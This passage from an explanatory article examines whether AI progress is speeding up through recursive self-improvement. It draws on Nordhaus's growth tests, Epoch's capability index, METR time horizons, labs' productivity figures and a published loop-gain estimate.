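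| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s; 1% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | positive, but about a century away |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960 | negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Share rose, though not for computers in the latest years | positive, but over a century away |
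| Hidden gains appear as faster productivity growth in industries that use computers | No broad increase | negative |

Nordhaus used simple extrapolation to estimate how far away the singularity was. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At its recent rate of increase, that share would reach 80% around 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

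A revised version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in an economics journal before the boom in AI investment. That boom should push the test for information capital further in the positive direction. But Jones and Tonetti found that the share of income going to computers had fallen since 2000, which counts against easy substitution.

Nordhaus's tests are better at confirming an acceleration than at giving early warning of one. In one of Jones and Tonetti's cases, an economy that eventually explodes looks the same for 75 years as one that doesn't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that AI could improve rapidly at "narrow" skills, such as optimising algorithms, without improving much at the work most of the economy needs. In that case, the tests would stay negative while AI research accelerated. They show no sign that the exponent for the economy as a whole was above 1 before 2015,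 and they do not measure the exponent for AI.

### Index scores and time horizons

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year.

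If the index itself measures capability, a rise at a constant number of points per unit of time means an exponent of 0. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead defines capability as e raised to the power of the index, so the same rise is exponential growth, with an exponent of 1. Neither definition gives an exponent above 1 since 2024.

The speed-up in 2024 is just as ambiguous. If we attribute all of it to feedback and take the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 as the typical levels before and after, the exponent is about 3.7 on the index and 1.03 on the exponential scale. The 3.7 would change if Epoch chose a different zero point for its index.

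Much of the rise also comes from outside the software loop. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, this adds 9 to 10 points a year. Algorithms that become three times as efficient each year add about 7. The total is slightly above the observed trend, and growth in training compute accounts for more than half of it. A steady rise in the index is therefore compatible with a software exponent well below 1.

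METR's time horizons show more acceleration. Its January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly seven months for 2019 to 2025. In the same table, the horizon grew about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If feedback caused all of the change in pace over that range, the exponent would be about 1.2, and the horizon would become infinite in 2027. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. With that doubling time, the exponent would be about 1.13 and the date would be 2029.

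These dates show that a month's difference in the doubling time shifts the fitted date by about two years. They are not forecasts, and an infinite horizon would mean much less than the phrase suggests. Larger computers also contributed to this series. METR can no longer follow the trend reliably because its tests contain few long tasks. It regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and in May 2026 it could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

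### Laboratories' own measures

AI laboratories have begun to report how much AI helps with their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers moved from chatbots to agents that write whole files of code. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's figures that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding agent appeared, and that each engineer produces about eight times as much code as before.

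*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several other measures:

- Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.
- OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.
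- Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

All of these measures suggest that AI is becoming more useful for research, but none gives an exponent directly. Lines of code don't measure discoveries, and people are poor judges of how much faster they work. The 100-fold increase in OpenAI's coding share measures what the company spends on AI help, not what it gets in return. A speedup measured at one time also doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating, because AI could make researchers four times as fast and then provide no further speedup.

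A test by METR comes closer to measuring research output. It uses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, or about 4% each. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4%, but the AI models made only small contributions. If METR gave the same task to successive generations of AI, it could measure how research output changes with capability.

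### Estimating the software loop in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, combines the available figures into a loop gain. In the September 2026 version, acceleration in AI capability sustains itself, with no growth in outside inputs, if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- r, the returns to software research
- the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%
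- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%

Cunningham and his co-authors estimate from growth rates that r is 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs seem to have tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on the exponential version of Epoch's index, assuming that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute. The loop therefore requires the second number to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

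They estimate the actual gain from Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point, which makes the loop gain about 0.56. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

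This conclusion holds even if the code figures are taken at face value, because an eightfold increase over 16 points is about 14% per point, still slightly below the threshold. But the result is sensitive to how fast algorithms have improved, and the paper cites estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. In the next table, research effort grows threefold a year throughout, and only the pace of algorithmic progress varies.

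| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per index point needed | Loop gain if research became 4 times as productive | Loop gain if it became twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, combined with Anthropic's survey figure, passes the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors consider that survey figure very likely too high. Faster engineers also do not raise research output in proportion, because research needs compute as well. The estimate of algorithmic progress may also be too high when compute is fixed. In an extreme case, capability stops rising once better algorithms have no larger computers to run on.

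The loop gain could also be higher now than the table implies, because the 9% is an average over 16 points, whereas the threshold concerns the next point. If the first eight points made research only 1.2 times as productive and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the last eight would have added about 15% each, which is right at the threshold.

The calculation covers only the software loop and leaves out investment in chips and data, which would add to the feedback. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their condition also applies only at the current level of capability. A loop gain above 1 would show that progress was accelerating by itself at that level, but the gain could fall below 1 again if data, compute or experiments became scarce.
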